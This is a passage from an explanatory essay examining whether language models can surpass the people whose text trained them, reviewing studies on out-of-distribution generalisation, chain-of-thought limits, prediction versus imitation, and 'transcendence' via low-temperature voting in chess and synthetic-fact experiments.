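According to *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026), growing evidence suggests that larger models and more data of the same kind often make little difference to length generalisation, although they lower the loss on ordinary text. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026), performance on longer texts peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 training steps and then declined with further training. Weight decay made this decline worse, although it had helped networks find the rule for modular addition, so a bias that suits one task may be wrong for another. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, reduced the decline.

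*Extrapolation by Association* (2025) proposes that a model can solve a problem outside its training distribution by using skills learned from similar problems, and demonstrates such transfer between artificial tasks that share a procedure. If large language models do the same, they can draw on far more skills than a small network trained on a single task.

### New combinations

Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) describes two standard tests. In SCAN, a model translates commands such as "look opposite left twice" into sequences of actions. It sees "jump" only on its own during training, then has to translate longer commands that contain the word. In COGS, a model translates sentences into logical formulas. Phrases like "the cake on the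 plate" appear only as objects in the training sentences, and one of the tests uses them as subjects.

Earlier studies found that small transformers handle a familiar word in a new position fairly well, but a familiar kind of phrase in a new position badly. Some researchers object that the phrase test is unfair because the training sentences don't contain enough information to determine the answer. Moisio and colleagues consider this objection too strict. They suspect that the models did badly on phrases because the training sets contained many different words but few ways of building a phrase. When they varied the number of constructions, performance rose with variety about equally for words and for phrases.

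*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) also found that the diversity of the training images mattered, not just their number. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) likewise found that image generators gained more from training on many distinct combinations than from a larger dataset.

A model may handle some kinds of novelty much better than others. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) tested models that write short programs. One test changed only how common different programs were. Models trained on diverse data solved about 19% of problems at the first attempt whichever mixture they were tested on, while models trained on a narrower mixture could drop to about 10%. Another test used kinds of programs that were absent from the training data. The models were almost as accurate on programs that did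 something new, but programs with a new grammatical structure were much harder, and more computing power did not easily close the gap.

### The "Mirage" study

A well-known argument that models fail outside their training distribution concerns chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on an artificial task so that they knew exactly what was in the data. Each problem consists of a short string of letters and a list of operations. One operation moves every letter 13 places through the alphabet, and another moves the first letter to the end. The first turns APPL into NCCY, and the second then turns NCCY into CCYN. The training examples include the intermediate string as well as the answer.

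Zhao and colleagues then changed the task, the length or the format:

- **Task.** On familiar pairs of operations, the models got the whole chain right every time. After training on three of the four possible pairs, they were right on the fourth 0.01% of the time.
- **Length.** Models trained on strings of four letters were perfect on four and never right on two, three, five or six. They tended to add or drop letters until their output had the familiar length.
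- **Format.** Accuracy fell steadily as random tokens were inserted, deleted or replaced.

On the fourth pair, the models wrote the correct intermediate step and then a wrong answer, apparently copied from the most similar pair they had seen. Given a familiar pair in reverse order, they wrote the wrong step but reached the right answer, because these two operations give the same result in either order. When Zhao and colleagues added a third operation for which the order does matter, this accidental success disappeared. They concluded that apparent reasoning can be "a mirage" produced by memorised or interpolated patterns.

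The hardest versions of the task test include an operation that never appears in training. Nobody could know what its label means, so people would inevitably score zero too. The models' failure on the fourth pair is more informative, because they had seen both operations in training.

Zhao and colleagues also support their view with a theorem. In simplified form, it states that

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks with more data,

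where B is the largest possible error on one example and Δ measures the difference between the training and test distributions, from 0 to 1. This is an upper limit on the error. If the distributions do not overlap at all, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2B, but the error can never exceed B anyway. The theorem therefore allows a model to fail on unfamiliar inputs without implying that it will.

### Whether the results carry over to large models

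In the blog post *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke raises three objections to the study. First, a model with about 600,000 weights may be too small to reason at all, so its failures may be weak evidence about models thousands of times larger. Second, Goedecke argues that the letter task is computation rather than reasoning, because it requires following a fixed procedure, whereas a reasoning model can notice a mistake and try another approach. Third, Zhao and colleagues never compare their models with people, who also reason badly outside their own fields. A weakness that people share does not place models below them, so this objection matters for the ceiling argument.

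The objection about size is weaker now that Zhao and colleagues' paper covers larger models. They trained models from scratch with up to 3 billion weights, and further trained two existing language models, LLaMA3-8B (8 billion weights) and Qwen3-14B (14 billion), on the letter task. On new pairs of operations, LLaMA3-8B was right 8.52% of the time and Qwen3-14B 0.01%. After training on only two-step problems, Qwen3-14B solved 0.26% of three-step problems.

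But a smaller model from the same family did far better in another experiment. In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to apply lists of operations, such as reversal and duplication, to strings of symbols. The training problems had three steps, and the test problems had up to nine.

| Steps in the test problem | Correct, with written steps | Correct, answer only |
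|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99% | 76% |
| 5 | 96% | 30% |
| 7 | 89% | 11% |
| 9 | 79% | 5% |

Liang and colleagues also ran versions in which one operation appeared only in single-step problems during training. The model still solved between 67% and 87% of nine-step problems, depending on the operation.

Liang and colleagues' explanation is that a long problem may be new as a whole even though each step is familiar. The model writes down the current string and the remaining operations, which together form another problem of a kind it has already practised. When they left the full state out of the written steps, average accuracy on seven-step problems fell from 85% to 68%. Errors still build up, so a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes nine steps without a mistake only 91% of the time. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a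 model that splits a problem into separate subproblems. The model stayed accurate on problems much longer than its training examples, and its accuracy declined only when the subproblems became longer than any it had trained on.

Model size cannot explain why Qwen3-4B succeeded where Qwen3-14B failed. The variety of the training data is a more likely reason. Liang and colleagues used five operations, which can form 125 different three-step lists, while Zhao and colleagues used only a few pairs. If every training problem has exactly two steps, a model can fit the data equally well by carrying out every operation on the list or by always carrying out two. But the experiments also differ in other ways, and neither isolates variety as the cause.

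A few extra examples can make a large difference. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, adding about 0.015% of data from the new task let the models master it quickly. The researchers see this as a small extension of the training distribution, but so few examples could hardly contain the answers to most of the test problems. The examples probably helped the models settle on the right rule. The effect can be smaller. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026), Qwen3-8B solved no two-step problems without two-step examples, even with 64 attempts at each. With 250 examples, it solved 33.6% within 64 attempts, but its success rate on some operations remained zero.

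Altabaa and colleagues found that small models sometimes outperform large ones and sometimes do worse. Without written reasoning, the five large language models they tested failed to identify the more common symbol in long inputs, although small networks trained for that task succeeded. With reasoning switched on, OpenAI's GPT-5, a model from 2025, solved most of the tasks at lengths of up to 128, including many that the small networks never learned. Experiments on small models can show that a kind of failure is possible, but they do not reliably predict which problems a large model will fail to solve.

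The second half of premise 1 is therefore false as a general law. Models often fail outside their training distribution, but they can succeed when their bias suits the task or when a new problem breaks down into familiar steps. Many hard problems that people care about, including mathematical proofs, consist of such steps, although finding the right steps is much harder than following a list of them.

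### What is unfamiliar to a model trained on the web

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the training data for the task, so they knew what was new to the model. Nobody can say with confidence what is new to a model trained on much of the public web. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the data behind leading commercial models are not public, so they cannot measure how far a test question lies from the training distribution.

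Publishing the data would only partly solve the problem. A search can find exact copies of a question, but it may miss the same problem in another language, with other names or in another field. A text's absence from the data also doesn't prove that its probability was close to zero. A test that is unlike a small model's training data may also resemble a large model's. Moisio and colleagues cite work in which pretrained language models handled the COGS phrases in new positions without difficulty, because their earlier training had already included that kind of sentence.

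This makes premise 1 hard to test on the models that matter most. If "out of distribution" comes to mean whatever a model gets wrong, the premise is true by definition and predicts nothing. A sceptic can suppose that a large model solved a strange problem because its training data contained something similar, while a defender can explain a failure by supposing that the data contained nothing of the kind. Neither can check the training data of most leading models.

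## Predicting people and imitating people

A base model learns to predict what people will write, and that can take more ability than the writers needed to write it. Premise 3 of the ceiling argument, that a copy cannot beat its original, assumes instead that a language model is a kind of copying machine.

### When prediction is harder than writing

The best-known version of this argument comes from Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. GPTs are OpenAI's language models, but the argument covers any model that learns by predicting text. It has four steps:

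- Training rewards a model for predicting the token the writer actually wrote, not for writing something a person might have written.
- Writers often put down things they did not have to work out, because they started from the answer or copied it from the world.
- Predicting such text can therefore take more ability than writing it.
- So the training task still rewards improvement after a model has become as able as the people who wrote the text.

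Yudkowsky's simplest example is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes and then the primes themselves. To produce the line "8633, 89, 97", the writer picked 89 and 97 and multiplied them. A model that has seen only 8633 has to find its factors to predict the rest of the line, for instance by dividing by each prime in turn until 89, the 24th, leaves no remainder. A computer can multiply primes with hundreds of digits in a fraction of a second, but recovering them from the product is so hard that common forms of encryption depend on it. If each line gave the primes first, the model would only have to multiply.

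Hashes work the same way. A hash function turns any text into a short scrambled code, and a good one is practically impossible to reverse. Anyone can write a list of codes, each followed by the text that produced it, but predicting the text from the code would require reversing the function.

Yudkowsky does not expect language models to factor large numbers. The examples show only that predicting a writer can require more ability than the writer has. This also happens in ordinary text whenever people record something they could not have foreseen. Scientists write up their results after running an experiment, while a model has to predict the results from the description of the methods. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives the hypothetical example of doctors keeping case notes on a disease they do not understand. The doctors only have to record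 that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later developed a fever, but a model would need something like a theory of the disease to predict the fever reliably. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made the general point in an interview transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), where he called text "a projection of the world".

A perfect predictor would therefore refute premise 3. Its output would be statistically indistinguishable from human text, yet anyone could use it to factor a number by giving it that number as the start of a line in the list.

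Real models, though imperfect, predict text better than people. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) asked 60 people to guess the next token in passages from the web, showing them the right answer after each guess. The participants were right 29% of the time, while GPT-3, a large OpenAI model from 2020, was right 56% of the time. Even a model with less than a thousandth as many weights as GPT-3 beat every participant. Practice made little difference, since the seven people who guessed more than 500 tokens scored about average. Part of the gap may come from people's unfamiliarity with how models split text into tokens, because the gap shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole words.

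The small model in this experiment wrote far worse than most people do. Predicting text and writing it are different skills, as Yudkowsky's argument requires, but being superhuman at prediction doesn't make a model superhuman at anything else.

### Whether training would build the skill

Yudkowsky argues that the task of predicting the internet is not capped at human ability. He calls it "naked mathematical truth" that this task is harder than being a human, and concludes that it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking the way humans do. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, agrees that the task has no such cap but disputes what Yudkowsky infers from this.

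Kulveit replies that human brains also make predictions, about what their senses will receive, and that doing this perfectly would be just as hard. For example, the physicists who discovered the Higgs boson had to predict what huge numbers of particle collisions would look like in their detectors. According to Kulveit, people and models differ in the data they predict, in their design and in the limits on their resources. Neither can predict everything, so both have to use their limited capacity where it reduces error most. The fact that a loss function would reward an ability is therefore only weak evidence that a model will acquire it, just as people can't predict lottery numbers even though doing so would make them money.

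In the comments under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky accepted a narrower reading, in which the training task is harder than matching human performance at it. The two therefore agree that the task doesn't limit a model to human ability, but they leave open how far beyond it a real model would get.

Another commenter illustrated the problem using a version of rock, paper, scissors in which a player sees an encrypted copy of the opponent's move in advance. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, which may be harder than proving a famous theorem. But a program can win a third of its games without learning anything about encryption, so the difficulty of perfect play doesn't show how good a program is.

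Some arithmetic shows how weak the incentive to learn a rare skill can be. Researchers often measure loss in bits, where halving the probability of the true token adds one bit. Suppose one token in a billion depends on a certain skill, and the skill saves 40 bits each time. This is generous, since even a blind guess among 50,000 tokens costs only about 16 bits. The average saving is

40 / 1,000,000,000 = 0.00000004 bits per token.

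If a model got slightly better at predicting punctuation and saved 0.1 bits on one token in a hundred, it would save an average of 0.001 bits per token, 25,000 times as much as the rare skill would save. As long as such improvements remain, they will account for most of the changes to the weights, and training may end before the model learns the rare skill.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turn this idea into a theory. They treat a model's knowledge as a collection of separate skills, each of which it has either learned or not, and assume that it learns the most useful ones first. In one version, a model needs at least τ examples of a skill to learn it, so training on D examples can teach only skills for which

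D × p ≥ τ,

where p is the share of examples that use the skill. In three trillion tokens, a skill needed once in a billion tokens comes up 3,000 times. Whether that is enough depends on τ, for which the theory gives no general value. Training on the same text repeatedly would not help, according to *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), because it adds no new examples of rare skills.

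Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial dataset of 500 small tasks, some much more common than others. In each task, a network had to say whether the number of ones in three particular positions in a long string was odd or even. The networks learned the tasks roughly in order of frequency, and each task needed a rough minimum amount of data to be learned at all. The evidence from language models was less clear, because predictions on most tokens improved at several model sizes instead of jumping at one. Michaud and colleagues attribute this to several skills contributing to the same prediction.

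The calculation also treats the rare skill as unrelated to the rest of the data. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work in which broad training supplied the prerequisites for a narrow skill. Factoring large numbers has little to do with anything else on the web, so a model would have to build that skill almost from nothing. But predicting the result of an experiment draws on knowledge that also helps predict textbooks, case notes and other papers. The reply about incentives is therefore strong against the list of primes but much weaker against the results sections.

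### The objective and the finished system

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that people who treat the phrase "next-token predictor" as settling what a model can do confuse the process that shaped the system with the way it works. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but someone solving a maths problem isn't thinking about either. Alexander draws a closer parallel from predictive coding, a neuroscience theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input. A child may learn to add partly because it helps them predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but once they have learned, they solve the problem by adding.

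Alexander's example from AI is a study of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Researchers at Anthropic found that the model represents quantities such as its position in the line as points on spiral curves in six dimensions, and compares them by rotating the curves. The training objective was only to predict the next token, but the model learned to compare lengths, much as the small network trained on modular addition learned to add by rotation.

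A system can meet its training objective without finding the process behind the text. On the If Anyone Builds It site, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a model trained on texts from before 1601 that has to predict each position of Mars in Tycho Brahe's journal. Training would strengthen any part of the model that could work out when Mars would seem to reverse direction across the sky, even though Brahe never discovered the laws behind this motion. But a model could also predict Mars by interpolating between recorded positions, a method that wouldn't work for a newly discovered comet. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in a note that language models trained on orbital trajectories have failed to apply Newtonian mechanics.

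### What a model can work out and what it writes

A model that had learned more than people know would still often write what people would write, including their mistakes. For example, some pupils always subtract the smaller digit in each column from the larger one, so they write 52 − 38 = 26 instead of 14. A perfect predictor will continue with 26 if the prompt contains several answers by such a pupil, but with 14 if it looks like a teacher's answer key. Lowering the temperature would not correct the pupil's error, because the wrong answer is the pupil's most common one.

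Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who plays a particular person and guesses which errors that person will make. She can guess correctly without being equally prone to those errors herself. Kulveit answers that the simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to run through the faulty process behind it, and that only an absurdly powerful mind could predict random errors. A model may well predict the pupil's systematic errors by running through the pupil's faulty process. But the same model also has to predict the answer key, so it needs the correct method as well.

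What a model reveals may therefore depend on the wording of the prompt. Cunningham illustrates this with two prompts about the planet Venus. One is a question, "where will Venus be on June the 16th?" The other is an unfinished sentence for the model to complete, "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be". Suppose the training data contain many observations that follow a cycle no astronomer has noticed, and the model has learned that cycle. It should answer the question as an astronomer would, using the accepted theory, but complete the sentence according to the cycle. If someone asked whether there was an undiscovered pattern, the model would answer that none was known.

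Cunningham's example was hypothetical, but a test in neuroscience has since come close to it. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), Luo, Rechardt and colleagues took 200 abstracts of recent journal articles and made a second version of each with a different but plausible result. They asked 171 people who worked or were training in neuroscience to pick the real one. They did not ask the models to choose, but computed which version of the text was more predictable for each model. This resembles Cunningham's second prompt, since it tests the model's prediction of what a paper will report.

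The 15 models averaged 81.4% accuracy and the experts 63.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Counting only answers from experts in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on the item raised the human score to 66.2%. The models did no better on articles from early 2023 than on later ones, and other checks also showed no sign that they had memorised the abstracts. They did much worse when given only the sentences that differed, so they were using the background and methods too.

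Luo and colleagues also compared which items were hard for the models and for the experts. Item difficulty had a correlation of 0.75 between models, but only 0.15 between models and experts. If the models had only reproduced what neuroscientists expect, the same items should have been hard for both. Base models also did slightly better than versions trained for conversation, and Luo and colleagues suspect that conversational training interferes with scientific inference. These results are the best evidence in this debate that predicting human text can teach a model something the experts who write such text do not know, or at least cannot use.

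The advantage is sometimes smaller. In *SciPredict* (2026), a test of predicting experimental outcomes in the natural sciences, models were right between 14% and 26% of the time and human experts about 20%. The experts were much better at judging when to trust their own predictions. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered unpredictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable.

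### Asking for a more able character

Conjecture's *Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous researcher janus, treats a language model as a simulator and the characters in its text as simulacra. The model is distinct from its characters, just as the laws of physics are distinct from the rocks and people whose movements they govern. It applies the rules it has learned about how text continues, and the result may be a fool or an expert, depending on the prompt. Training makes the text realistic but not necessarily correct. According to janus, a model can simulate characters at any level of competence up to the limit of its own power.

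A poor answer may therefore reflect the character a model is simulating more than the model's ability. janus quotes a user who got a correct answer by telling a model to simulate a "supersmart version of itself", but warns that no prompt is guaranteed to bring out everything a model knows, so tests can underestimate it. An earlier Astral Codex Ten essay applies the idea to ChatGPT. According to the essay, ChatGPT is still simulating, but training with human ratings made it always play the same character, a helpful, harmless and honest assistant.

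In March 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Sutskever that predicting the next token might only ever match human performance. Sutskever replied that one could ask a good enough model what a person with "great insight, wisdom, and capability" would do, even if no such person existed, because the model might be able to extrapolate from real people. When Patel asked where the model would get that insight, Sutskever said it would come from the data of regular people. He argued that to predict people well, a model has to learn how their thoughts, feelings and ideas lead to what they do. It could then predict what someone with a different mix of characteristics would do, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

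Whether a model can exceed the people it learned from depends on how it generalises. Suppose the data contained proofs labelled with their authors' skill, from 1 to 10, and a prompt asked for a proof at level 12. A model that had learned how greater skill changes a proof might write one better than any in the data, but a model that had learned ten separate styles could not, although it might fit the data equally well.

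A more basic objection is that the model may only predict what people would write for such a character. Minds far above the human level appear mainly in fiction, whose writers could not supply the insights. They describe how impressed everyone was, or announce that the genius solved the problem and leave out the solution. If the greatest mathematician of all time stands up in a story to explain a proof, the most likely continuation is a speech that sounds brilliant. A better predictor would imitate that speech more convincingly, but the mathematics would be no more likely to be right. Asking for a genius can still help by steering the model towards the best human writing in its data, but this gain is much smaller than the one Sutskever proposed.

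The objection is weaker when the labels come from the world instead of a writer's imagination. janus cites the Decision Transformer, a model that learns to predict the actions in recorded attempts at a task, given the score still to be earned in each attempt. According to janus, when the prompt specifies a high score, the model can match the best methods for learning from fixed recordings, even if the recordings show random behaviour. The task produced the scores, so they carry information about which actions work, and the model doesn't have to rely on anyone's idea of what an expert would do. Most text has no such label, but some does, such as a program that appears next to its test results.

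## How a model trained on many people can outperform each of them

A model that only imitates people can score higher than any of them, because it learns from all of them at once. Zhang and colleagues call this transcendence and worked out when it can happen. Premise 3 of the ceiling argument, that a copy cannot beat its original, can be proved in the simplest case, but the proof depends on assumptions that real language models do not meet.

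### Why an exact imitator is only average

Suppose there are k demonstrators, and demonstrator i responds to an input x with output y with probability fᵢ(y|x). For each training example, one demonstrator picked at random supplies the output. The data then follow a mixture of all the demonstrators:

f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(y|x).

A reward r(x, y) measures how good an output is. In chess it could be 1 for the best move in a position and 0 for any other. R(f) is the average reward, over a set of test inputs, of someone who responds according to f. A model f̂ achieves transcendence if it earns more than the best demonstrator:

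R(f̂) > maxᵢ R(fᵢ).

Zhang and colleagues assume an ideal learner with unlimited data that can fit any function. They also assume that all the demonstrators respond to the same kinds of input and contribute equally. The cross-entropy loss is then lowest when the model copies the mixture exactly, so f̂ = f̄. Drawing an output from the mixture is the same as picking a demonstrator at random and letting that person respond. Therefore

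R(f̂) = (1/k) Σᵢ R(fᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(fᵢ).

If three players find the best move in 40%, 50% and 60% of positions, a model that imitates them exactly finds it in 50%. It cannot beat the best player, and it equals the best player only if all of them are equally good.

The proof doesn't apply if the program changes the probabilities before it draws an output. In Cunningham's framework, the model gives the average of people's answers, which can be more accurate than any one person's. Chess moves and words can't be averaged this way, but a program can choose the most common one.

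### Low temperature as a vote

Lowering the temperature to τ raises every probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. As τ approaches 0, nearly all the probability goes to the most likely output. Because each demonstrator has an equal share in the mixture, always choosing the mixture's most likely output amounts to holding a vote among the demonstrators. The output with the most votes wins, even without a majority.

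Suppose three chess players each choose the best move in a certain position half the time, and otherwise each makes a mistake that the other two don't make. A model that learned the equal mixture of their moves would give the best move a probability of 1/2 and each of the three mistakes 1/6. Sampling from those probabilities would pick the best move half the time, but always choosing the most likely move would pick it every time.

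Now suppose all three favour the same mistake, choosing it 60% of the time and the best move 40%. The vote goes to the mistake, and the model does worse than any of the players.

| Temperature | Best move found, different mistakes | Best move found, same mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 96% | 16% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

When players make different mistakes, the best move can be the most common one even if each player usually misses it. If three players each find the best move 30% of the time and otherwise each make a different mistake, the best move accounts for 30% of their combined moves and each mistake for about 23%. With k such players, the best move is the most common as long as each plays it more than 1/(k + 1) of the time, which is just under 1% for 100 players.

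Zhang and colleagues prove that a model outperforms its best demonstrator at every sufficiently low temperature if, and only if, it would do so by always choosing the most likely output. (Their formula applies the temperature to the probabilities instead of the raw scores, which changes the results at moderate temperatures but not close to zero.) They show that this condition holds in two simple cases.

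A model can outperform even a single demonstrator if the demonstrator's mistakes are random. Suppose the demonstrator sometimes chooses an output at random and otherwise gives the right one. The random choices are spread over all possible outputs, so the right one remains the most likely, and a model sampled at low temperature makes no mistakes.

*CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) reports a practical example with both kinds of error. Badanin trained a small language model to describe chess games the way a larger model did. Always taking the small model's most likely output removed the larger model's random variation, so the small model matched the larger model's typical claims better than a second sample from the larger model did. But the small model also copied the larger model's factual errors, such as sacrifices that never happened. About 4.5% of its descriptions contradicted the game, almost the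 same share as the larger model's. After Badanin used an automatic check to remove the faulty descriptions from the training data, the rate fell to 0.5%. Lowering the temperature could not do this, because it favors common answers whether or not they are right.

The other case involves specialists who are always right in their own field and guess at random outside it. Suppose a doctor and a lawyer answer questions with four options, half medical and half legal. Each scores 100% in one field and 25% in the other, for an average of 62.5%. On every question, an equal mixture of their answers gives the right option a probability of 0.625 and each wrong option 0.125. Sampling from it also averages 62.5%, but at low temperature the model answers every question correctly.

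### The ChessFormer experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on games from Lichess, a free chess site whose database holds about a billion games from January to October 2023. They trained several networks, called ChessFormers, with 50 million weights each. One learned only from players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500, which is about average for the site. The networks learned to predict the written record of a game one character at a time, without being told the rules or shown the board. A network lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

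Each ChessFormer played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess engine, to get a Glicko-2 rating, which is similar to an Elo rating. At a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 models both reached about 1500, although one passage in the paper puts the 1000 model nearer 1450. Even at 1450, that model would score about 93% of the points against the best players in its training data. The models exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts.

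To find the source of the improvement, Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to compare the 1000 model's moves at different temperatures in positions from 100 of its games.

| Temperature | Estimated chance of winning | Move is Stockfish's first choice | Move is among Stockfish's top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 66.9% |

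The chance of winning rises by only about two percentage points per move on average. Most of this gain comes from a small number of positions, with gains of more than five points in some of them. Weak players often play reasonably until they make one blunder. If different players blunder in different positions, the vote avoids most of them.

After about move 15, though, nearly every position is new, so the data contain at most one player's move there and there is no actual vote. The network has to estimate from similar positions what a crowd of weak players would do. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their theory, unlike the experiment, assumes demonstrators for every input. ChessFormer's success therefore depended on generalising as well as on voting.

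Zhang and colleagues report that the 1500 model only reached about the level of the players in its data, and they suspect that those players were too much alike. In positions that came up often enough to compare players' choices, moves varied most in the data capped at 1000, less at 1300 and least at 1500. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes. If most 1500-rated players have the same gap in understanding, taking a vote among them will not correct it.

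This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin. It is a trend across three datasets, and it excludes most middlegame positions because they are too rare. The size of the network may also matter. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a network of the same size on games with an average rating of 1690 and judged that it played below that level. It may be hard for a network with 50 million weights to play much better than 1500 without seeing the board.

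However, size cannot be the whole explanation, because a network this small can play considerably better when it learns from better players. Badanin's chess model played 200 games against the 1500 ChessFormer and 200 against Karvonen's network, which is the same size as ChessFormer but learned from games without the cap. Badanin's model was 363 Elo points stronger than ChessFormer but only 166 points stronger than Karvonen's network.

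Every good move that wins the vote is one that some players would have found, and the model's only advantage is that it finds such moves more consistently. Zhang and colleagues do not present their result as a step towards superintelligence. They write that removing errors is no evidence that a model can produce "novel solutions that a human expert would be incapable of devising".

Language models with between 163 million and 7 billion weights also answered questions about Wikipedia passages better at lower temperatures. This supports the idea that low temperature removes errors from text as well. But the test compares each model with itself at other temperatures, not with the people who wrote its training data, so it doesn't demonstrate transcendence.

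### When people share their mistakes

Outside chess, too, voting helps less when the voters make the same mistakes, because averaging cancels independent errors but keeps shared ones. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) reports ample evidence that a crowd's combined opinion is more accurate than its average member's, but only some evidence that it is more accurate than its best members'.

Shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single voter. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test of 15 language models in which models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote among all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. The same problem would arise in a crowd of people who had all read the same misleading textbook.

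Low temperature therefore cannot correct a popular myth, just as it cannot correct the pupil's subtraction error. A model can still answer a medical question as a doctor would, but only if doctors write more of the text about medicine than people who believe the myth do.

### Learning from the people who know

In real text, people do not contribute equally on every subject. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to this situation and distinguishes three ways for a model to outperform its demonstrators. In skill denoising, voting removes scattered errors. In skill selection, the model answers each question as the people who know the subject would. In skill generalisation, the model combines what different people know to answer questions that none of them could.

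Selection works because a mixture gives more weight to whoever writes most about a subject. Let g(a|x) be the probability that demonstrator a wrote a given response to input x, and let rₐ(x) be a's average reward on that input. For two demonstrators a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that an exact imitator can transcend only if

E[(rₐ(x) − r_b(x)) × (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0,

where E is the average over the test inputs. In words, people have to write more about the subjects on which they do better.

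Suppose the doctor now writes 90% of the medical answers and the lawyer 90% of the legal ones. Even at a temperature of 1, the model's score in each field is

0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 25% = 92.5%,

compared with 62.5% for either person. No vote is needed, because the proof that an exact imitator is only average assumed that everyone contributes equally to every input. If the proportions were reversed and each person wrote mostly about the other's field, the model would score 32.5%, much worse than either of them.

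The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If one person is always right, another is right half the time, and the better one writes 90% of the training data, the condition holds. But the model scores 95%, below the better person's 100%.

To test these ideas, Abreu and colleagues built an artificial world of about 25,000 fictional people, places and other entities, linked by about 54,500 facts, such as that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss. Each simulated expert has a version of this world in which some facts are wrong, for example with one place swapped for another. The experts write short paragraphs about the entities, and a language model learns from all their paragraphs. Because the world is fictional, the model cannot have read about it before. In the test, the model completes sentences such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is".

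In the denoising experiment, the experts made independent errors across the full set of facts. When each of 100 experts knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered over 80% of the questions correctly if it always chose the most likely output. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert, as the proof predicts.

For the selection experiment, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 groups and gave each expert particular areas of expertise. An expert who was right with probability s in one group of facts wrote down each fact in that group with probability

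αs + (1 − α).

With α = 1, experts write about facts in proportion to how well they know them, so a group they know with 90% accuracy gets nine times the coverage of one they know with 10% accuracy. With α = 0.8, the probabilities are 92% and 28%, so the ratio is only about three. Each expert knew 1% or 10% of the world, but with enough experts the model became almost perfect. It always did better when α was higher.

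These results show that the mechanisms can work, but the experiments make them unusually easy to use, because the facts are simple and the experts' areas of knowledge together cover the whole world. On the web, how well imitation works depends on the subject. Cunningham points out that language models answer questions about water like a hydrologist but questions about astrology like an astrologer, because those are the people who write about them. On subjects such as conspiracy theories, where the most active writers may be the least accurate, imitation could produce answers worse than the average person's.

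A model can also infer from a text what kind of person wrote it. Karvonen found that a simple classifier could tell from the inner layers of a network trained on chess games whether players were rated below 1550 or above 2050. It was 90.5% accurate, compared with 69.3% when applied to an untrained network. Nobody had given the network any ratings, but an estimate of the players' skill helps predict their next moves.

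Such clues can also make a model play worse than it could. When each game began with 20 random moves, Karvonen's network won only 16.7% of its games against the weakest level of Stockfish. Karvonen then adjusted the network's internal activity in the direction that distinguished strong players from weak ones, and its win rate rose to 43.2%. The network may have been playing like a beginner because the random moves looked like a beginner's. In games with a normal opening, the same adjustment raised the win rate only from 69.6% to 72.3%.

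### Combining what different people know

Voting and selection can only give answers that somebody in the data would give. Cunningham describes how a model might go further, using a linear model in which several features add up to an answer. Imagine a machine with three switches and a dial. When all the switches are up, the dial reads 8. Anna has also seen it read 4 with only the second switch down, and Ben has seen it read 6 with only the third switch down. Neither knows what it reads with both down. A model that learns from both of their notes can work it out:

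8 − 4 − 2 = 2.

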